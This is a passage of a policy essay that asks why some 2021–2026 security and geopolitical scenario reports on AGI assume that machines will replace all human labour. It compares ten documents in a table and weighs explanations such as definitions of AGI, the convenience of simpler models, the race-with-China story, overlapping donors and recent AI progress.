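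Rivalry could in turn make governments less willing to share output with their people. If the payments that replaced wages, 9 per cent of output, came out of investment, the machine economy would reinvest 31 per cent of output instead of 40 and grow by 5.5 per cent a year instead of 10. After twenty years, a rival that paid its people nothing would have an economy 2.3 times as large. The owners could avoid this slowdown by consuming less themselves. A country with a secure nuclear deterrent could also accept falling behind, if Fearon is right that a much richer rival still could not conquer it.

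A government that gets through the transition may be much harder to remove. The Cold War ended without a war between the superpowers largely because communist governments lost control at home, and their rivals could wait for that to happen. A government with automated factories, police and soldiers might survive a collapse in public support, so waiting would no longer be a safe strategy against it. The same would be true of a democracy that won the AI race and then stopped being democratic. Its allies would have to deal with a government that neither they nor its own citizens could replace.

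## Why does the assumption keep returning in national-security analysis?

A comparison of ten documents from 2021 to 2026 suggests that the assumption of full labour automation recurs mainly in papers about AGI, and that analysts who write about AI more broadly, or about the world economy, usually leave it out. The documents come from governments, universities, research firms and think tanks, but not from the AI field itself, where most scenario writers expect full automation eventually.

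A paper states the premise if it assumes machines can replace people in all work. It implies the premise if it assumes AI that can do all intellectual work, or describes the replacement of all workers as a possible result. Otherwise, it omits the premise.

In 2021, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, published a set of scenarios for 2040. In *Scenario 3*, the United States and China trade heavily while competing for influence. Ageing countries recruit guest workers to fill service jobs, and rising Chinese wages push production to India, Southeast Asia and parts of Africa. Labour is still scarce enough to affect where companies put their factories.

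*The Four GEO Scenarios* (2026), from the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, describes four versions of the global economic order in 2040. Ageing populations and migration continue in all of them. In one, GX, a few technology companies in the United States and China dominate the world economy, yet other businesses still compete for talent. The team also listed seven extreme events that it left out, largely because it found them implausible, including a global war and the break-up of the European Union. Machines that replace human workers appear in neither the scenarios nor this list.

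*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) for the research firm Rhodium Group, describes two scenarios for 2035. In Winning, the United States and its partners pool their markets to match China's scale. In Game Over, China supplies much of the world's connectivity, devices and AI services. When they estimate which countries will buy the most humanoid robots, they count shrinking populations and dangerous jobs among the reasons to buy, so they still expect countries to pay to relieve a shortage of workers.

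Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, comes closer to the premise of full labour automation. Writing for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs in cooperation with Austria's defence ministry, he argues that computing capacity and access to data are replacing population and army size as measures of power. In one test he cites, 20 people using the Pentagon's Maven targeting system matched a 2,000-person team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is a hundredfold reduction in labour, but the work still required 20 people. Späth also lists the concentration of talent among the factors that will decide the contest between the United States and China.

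RAND has not always assumed full labour automation. In *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) describe four futures that differ in who controls AI: American companies, the US government, Chinese organisations after a surprise breakthrough, or an international consortium of governments and companies. They think AI might even become a geopolitical actor with its own motives. But they mention job losses only as a topic already covered in public debate, and AGI only as a possibility governments should prepare for.

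| Document | Publisher and year | Full labour automation | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI | US intelligence community, 2021 | Omitted | Guest workers fill jobs and Chinese wages rise |
| Pavel and colleagues | RAND, 2023 | Omitted | The futures differ only in who controls AI |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | CIGI, 2025 | Implied | Machines could displace all work in one scenario of five |
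| CFG | CFG, 2025 | Omitted | Most of the futures still need human workers |
| Pavel and colleagues | RAND, 2025 | Implied | AGI can do any intellectual task |
| Blavatnik School of Government | Oxford, January 2026 | Omitted | Firms compete for talent and ageing still matters |
| Sytsma | RAND, February 2026 | Stated | AI is a perfect substitute for human labour |
| Späth | Austrian Institute for International Affairs, July 2026 | Omitted | Population matters less, but talent remains decisive |
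| CNAS | CNAS, August 2026 | Omitted | AGI can do many tasks but may not be worth its cost |
| Goujon and colleagues | Rhodium Group, August 2026 | Omitted | Supply chains and alliances decide the outcome |

One document states the premise, two imply it and seven omit it. Some of these labels are debatable. A reader who thinks that CNAS and CFG imply the premise would count four that imply it and five that omit it. Some documents were chosen because they seemed likely to omit the premise, so the totals do not show how common it is in the field.

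All three documents that contain the premise are about AGI or superintelligence, and two of them come from RAND. Four documents from 2026 omit it, so it has not become standard. RAND's analysts omitted it in 2023, implied it in 2025 and stated it in 2026, but their subject also narrowed over that period from AI in general to AGI.

### Definitions and simpler models

Analysts may adopt the premise from AI companies along with the term "AGI". Sytsma, for instance, cites common definitions of AGI to defend perfect substitution. The comparison of the ten documents fits this explanation, since the premise appears only in those that discuss AGI or something beyond it.

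But analysts choose how to define AGI. CNAS, for example, uses a looser definition that leaves room for human workers. In 2025, Pavel and colleagues noted that other researchers had offered several definitions, but said their own work was less about defining AGI than about the effects of very capable AI.

Sytsma's report also draws on economics as much as on the AI companies, supporting the assumption with four papers by academic economists as well as OpenAI's charter. By Sytsma's account, one of the four treats advanced AI as a perfect substitute only for researchers, which is a much narrower claim. The premise enters a paper through its definitions, but an author still has to choose the broadest one.

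One reason to prefer the assumption is that it simplifies the mathematics. With perfect substitution, a modeller can describe each bloc's labour with a single number. If substitution is imperfect, according to Sytsma's appendix, whether a lead grows or fades depends on how much AI the blocs have already deployed, so the simple stability conditions are no longer enough to determine which will happen.

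Sytsma openly calls the assumption "a stylized limiting case". Economists often begin with such cases, as physicists begin with a frictionless surface. The simplification has a particular drawback in geopolitics, though, because the absolute number of workers drops out when Sytsma compares the two blocs, and population is one of the largest differences between China and the United States.

Mathematical convenience cannot explain the premise in scenarios without equations, such as RAND's eight futures or the Canadian workshop. But the premise does simplify the story. If machines do all the work, the winner depends on chips, energy and factories, and the writer can leave out birth rates, schools and trade unions. Analysts can keep such details if they want to. The Oxford team tracked at least ten variables, from China's behaviour to trust in democratic politics, and Benzell and colleagues kept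 human workers in a simulation of 17 regions.

### Planning for the improbable

In their 2025 report, Pavel and colleagues quote a warning from the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling that planners "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Schelling wrote this in the foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on the attack on Pearl Harbor. A possibility that planners have never seriously considered looks strange, and they take the strangeness as a sign that it is unlikely. They therefore never do the work that might correct the mistake.

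RAND has developed methods for this problem, so its analysts don't feel they must show that full automation is likely before they write about it. An analyst trained to look for the most probable future would probably have considered only AI that helps people work faster.

This training does not explain why analysts pick full automation from all the extreme possibilities they could study. The Oxford team also considered unlikely disasters, and it came up with a pandemic, ecosystem collapse and severe disruption of satellites. By Schelling's reasoning, the absence of AGI may be a weakness in the exercise, since the team may have overlooked it because it seemed strange. But there are far too many strange possibilities to study them all, and a rule that planners should consider them provides no way to choose among them.

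Schelling's warning against confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable now applies to RAND as well. AGI has become familiar to researchers who work on it every day and interview mostly AI experts. They may find it stranger to imagine that AGI arrives and hardly changes the balance of power, or that China never tries very hard to reach it first. None of RAND's eight futures has AGI arriving with little effect on the balance of power, although that possibility could matter just as much as the other eight to a government deciding how much to spend.

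### Who gains from a race?

Companies and officials can benefit from the story that the United States is racing China to a technology that will decide everything. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the history of this story, drawing on a study its writer carried out with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two other researchers.

By one account, American fears of losing an AI race to China emerged in 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The New Yorker later reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that if they restricted technologies such as facial recognition,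 American companies would fall behind Chinese ones.

The story then shaped policy. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. After that release, according to Transformer, senior officials grew more worried that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage.

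In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Altman had described a Chinese project of this kind seven years earlier. The commission described AGI as AI that matches or surpasses people in every kind of thinking, so its recommendation implied that machines could do all intellectual work, but did not cover physical work such as welding.

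Several people and companies that promoted the AI race profited from it. The data companies Palantir and Scale AI pressed for more military spending on AI, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. Aschenbrenner's investment fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Others used the race to oppose regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".

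*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a theory of why AGI suits this purpose. Ordinary hype is short-lived because customers soon find out whether a product works. In deep hype, the promise is so large and so far in the future that nobody can check it yet, which keeps investors and governments interested for longer. Promoters can also redefine a vague goal after a disappointment. Full labour automation fits this description well because it has no agreed date, and the company that achieved it could compete for all the money that employers now spend on wages, roughly half of American national income.

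A source that stands to gain from a claim can still be right. A shipyard that wants orders has an incentive to report that a rival navy is growing, but the report may be true. Belsunces Gonçalves analyses statements by people who promote AGI, which can show how their promises attract money but not whether the promises are false. Some of the promises have also become easier to check. After AI's recent results in mathematics, anyone who dismissed talk of AI mathematicians as hype would have to reconsider.

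The race story is a weak explanation for the assumption of full labour automation, because the story works just as well without it. Under President Trump, officials kept the race story but disagreed about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". His colleague David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Goujon and colleagues likewise want the United States and its allies to win, but they criticise the belief in Washington that America can lock in a permanent lead.

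Full automation is also an awkward prospect for companies to raise with politicians, because voters who expect to lose their jobs may demand taxes and restrictions that the companies oppose. And people who profit from the AI race do not always argue for it. Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI both promoted competition with China, but in *Superintelligence Strategy* they joined Hendrycks in opposing an American rush to superintelligence.

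### A small circle of writers and donors

The same names recur in this literature. Anton Korinek co-wrote the paper from which Sytsma quotes a definition of AGI to support perfect substitution, and he was one of the two reviewers Sytsma thanks. The donors named in the report include Coefficient Giving, which employs Binder. It also published Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth, which Sytsma cites.

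RAND's 2025 report shows a similar pattern. Pavel and colleagues begin by citing the scenarios of Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Kokotajlo. They chose interviewees from prominent commentators on AI, technology and geopolitics, preferring people who had written about all three. The 26 interviewees have probably read the same scenarios, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent opinions would be. RAND's AGI initiative also helped commission the papers by Kreps and colleagues, so some of the outside commentary on the AGI race began with a request from RAND.

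The links extend into government. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded RAND, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The funder also gave OpenAI $30 million. Jason Matheny, who became RAND's chief executive in 2022, had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at the National Security Commission on AI and the White House.

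RAND states that its donors have no influence over findings or recommendations, and that Sytsma's research was "independently initiated" within its AGI centre. The statement doesn't cover which subjects researchers have the money to study. RAND set up the centre to help governments prepare for AGI, and its staff would have much less to write about if they decided that AGI was unlikely or unimportant. That can affect which papers get written even if nobody interferes with their conclusions.

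There is good evidence that the money does not dictate opinions. At RAND, Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy that they say is meant neither to win the race to advanced AI nor to slow progress towards it. Fearon, writing in the collection that RAND helped commission, doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power conquer another. Transformer, which calls the race story overstated, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. If the same donor pays for both the analysis and criticism of it, the money seems to increase attention to AGI more than it promotes any one view.

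Overlap is also normal in a small field. Few economists have modelled full automation, so anyone who models it now will cite them, and they are the obvious reviewers. Sytsma's bibliography is not especially narrow. Only seven of its 39 entries are by writers known mainly for work on AI risk or AI forecasting: three by Davidson, one of them with Eth, and one each by Bostrom, Aschenbrenner, Karnofsky and Kokotajlo. Most of the rest are standard economics works and data sources.

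A closed circle would do more harm if it kept out objections, and one citation gives some cause for concern. Sytsma cites a 2019 post by Kokotajlo as the source for the sceptical view that rivals will erode any lead by copying it. But the post, "Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage", argues against the sceptics, and Sytsma cites it again in the next paragraph for that argument. Sytsma did build the sceptics' main argument into the model, where copying closes the gap in more than a fifth of the runs.

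### Has better AI persuaded the analysts?

The simplest explanation is that AI has improved and analysts have noticed. Mitre and Predd, who write about RAND's AGI work, recall that a decade ago few people expected AGI in their lifetimes, whereas policymakers and executives now have to take the possibility seriously. AI researchers' combined forecast for automating every occupation also moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey, and ChatGPT was released between the two.

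RAND's publications fit this account. In 2023 the experts Pavel and colleagues consulted thought China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI. Some believed the next breakthrough might come from smaller models. By 2025 the RAND team could cite models with high scores on doctoral-level exams, and by August 2026 Goujon and colleagues rated Chinese AI models as equal to those of the United States and its allies. An analyst who had followed these developments might reasonably take extreme forecasts more seriously.

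But AI has advanced much further in intellectual work than in robotics, and most firms that use it have not cut jobs. This progress supports RAND's 2025 definition of AGI, which covers intellectual tasks, better than it supports a model in which machines can do everything. Some of the analysts best informed about recent progress have not adopted the premise of full labour automation. Goujon and colleagues discuss an AI model that finds and exploits unknown software flaws by itself, and note that AI companies have begun to use their models to speed up the development of the next ones. They still describe a future in which winning depends on minerals, factories and allies.

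Progress in AI therefore explains why security analysts began to write about AGI, but not why some went on to assume that nobody would need to work. The broad definition and the convenience of the model are more plausible causes of that assumption.

### Telling the explanations apart

The six explanations lead to different expectations about who should adopt the premise and when.

| Main cause | Would Chinese analysts adopt the premise? | When should it spread? |
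|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Only if they define AGI as broadly | When analysts switch from "AI" to "AGI" |
| Simpler models | Yes, in economic models | When security analysts start to borrow growth models |
| Planning for extremes | Yes, if they also plan for unlikely disasters | At no particular time |
| The race story | Only if Chinese companies or officials gain from it | After changes in policy and military spending |
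| A small circle | Rarely, and mostly by citing American work | As donors give more |
| AI progress | Yes | After gains in capability, and later for physical work than for intellectual work |

The evidence from China is only indirect. CNAS found that AGI is not the guiding goal of China's AI community. China's main plan for using AI throughout its economy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and the country's economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a replacement for people.

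Some Chinese developers aim for AGI. In July 2026 the founder of Zhipu AI told employees that the company remained committed to it. Several prominent Chinese scientists also believe that true AGI needs a body to act in the physical world. If Chinese analysts defined AGI that way, it would include physical work from the start, and full labour automation would follow more easily than it does from RAND's definition.

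Official plans and company letters show what China is trying to build, but the test depends on which futures its analysts imagine. A military institute might study full automation and never publish the results. If Chinese scenarios of this kind do exist, one that reached the premise independently would count against the explanation based on a small circle, while one that cited *AI 2027* would show only that American ideas had spread to China. China also has its own reason to be interested in full automation, because its workforce is ageing and relief from demographic decline is among the most urgent aims of its AI plan.

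RAND's 2023 paper came out a year after ChatGPT and still did not assume full labour automation, so ChatGPT alone was not enough to prompt the assumption. The American chip controls of October 2022 came before ChatGPT, which suggests that the race with China was driving policy before most officials thought much about AGI.

The change of government in 2025 offers a better test of whether analysts tell officials what they want to hear. Several of President Trump's officials rejected the idea that AGI was near, so an analyst who wanted to please them had less reason to assume it. Yet RAND published its eight futures that July and Sytsma's model the following February, with a stronger version of the premise each time. This counts against the theory, but it does not separate the effect of AI progress from that of private donors, because AI kept improving and donors could keep giving under any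 president.

The treatment of physical work may distinguish these explanations better. If analysts were responding only to AI progress, they would assume that research and office work were automated first, and add shipyards and power stations only as robots improved. Sytsma assumes that all of this work is automated at once. Running the model with AI doing only computer work and people doing the rest would show how much the results depend on that assumption. If the leader still became a hundred times as rich about as often, the premise was mostly a convenience, and analysts could drop it without losing much.
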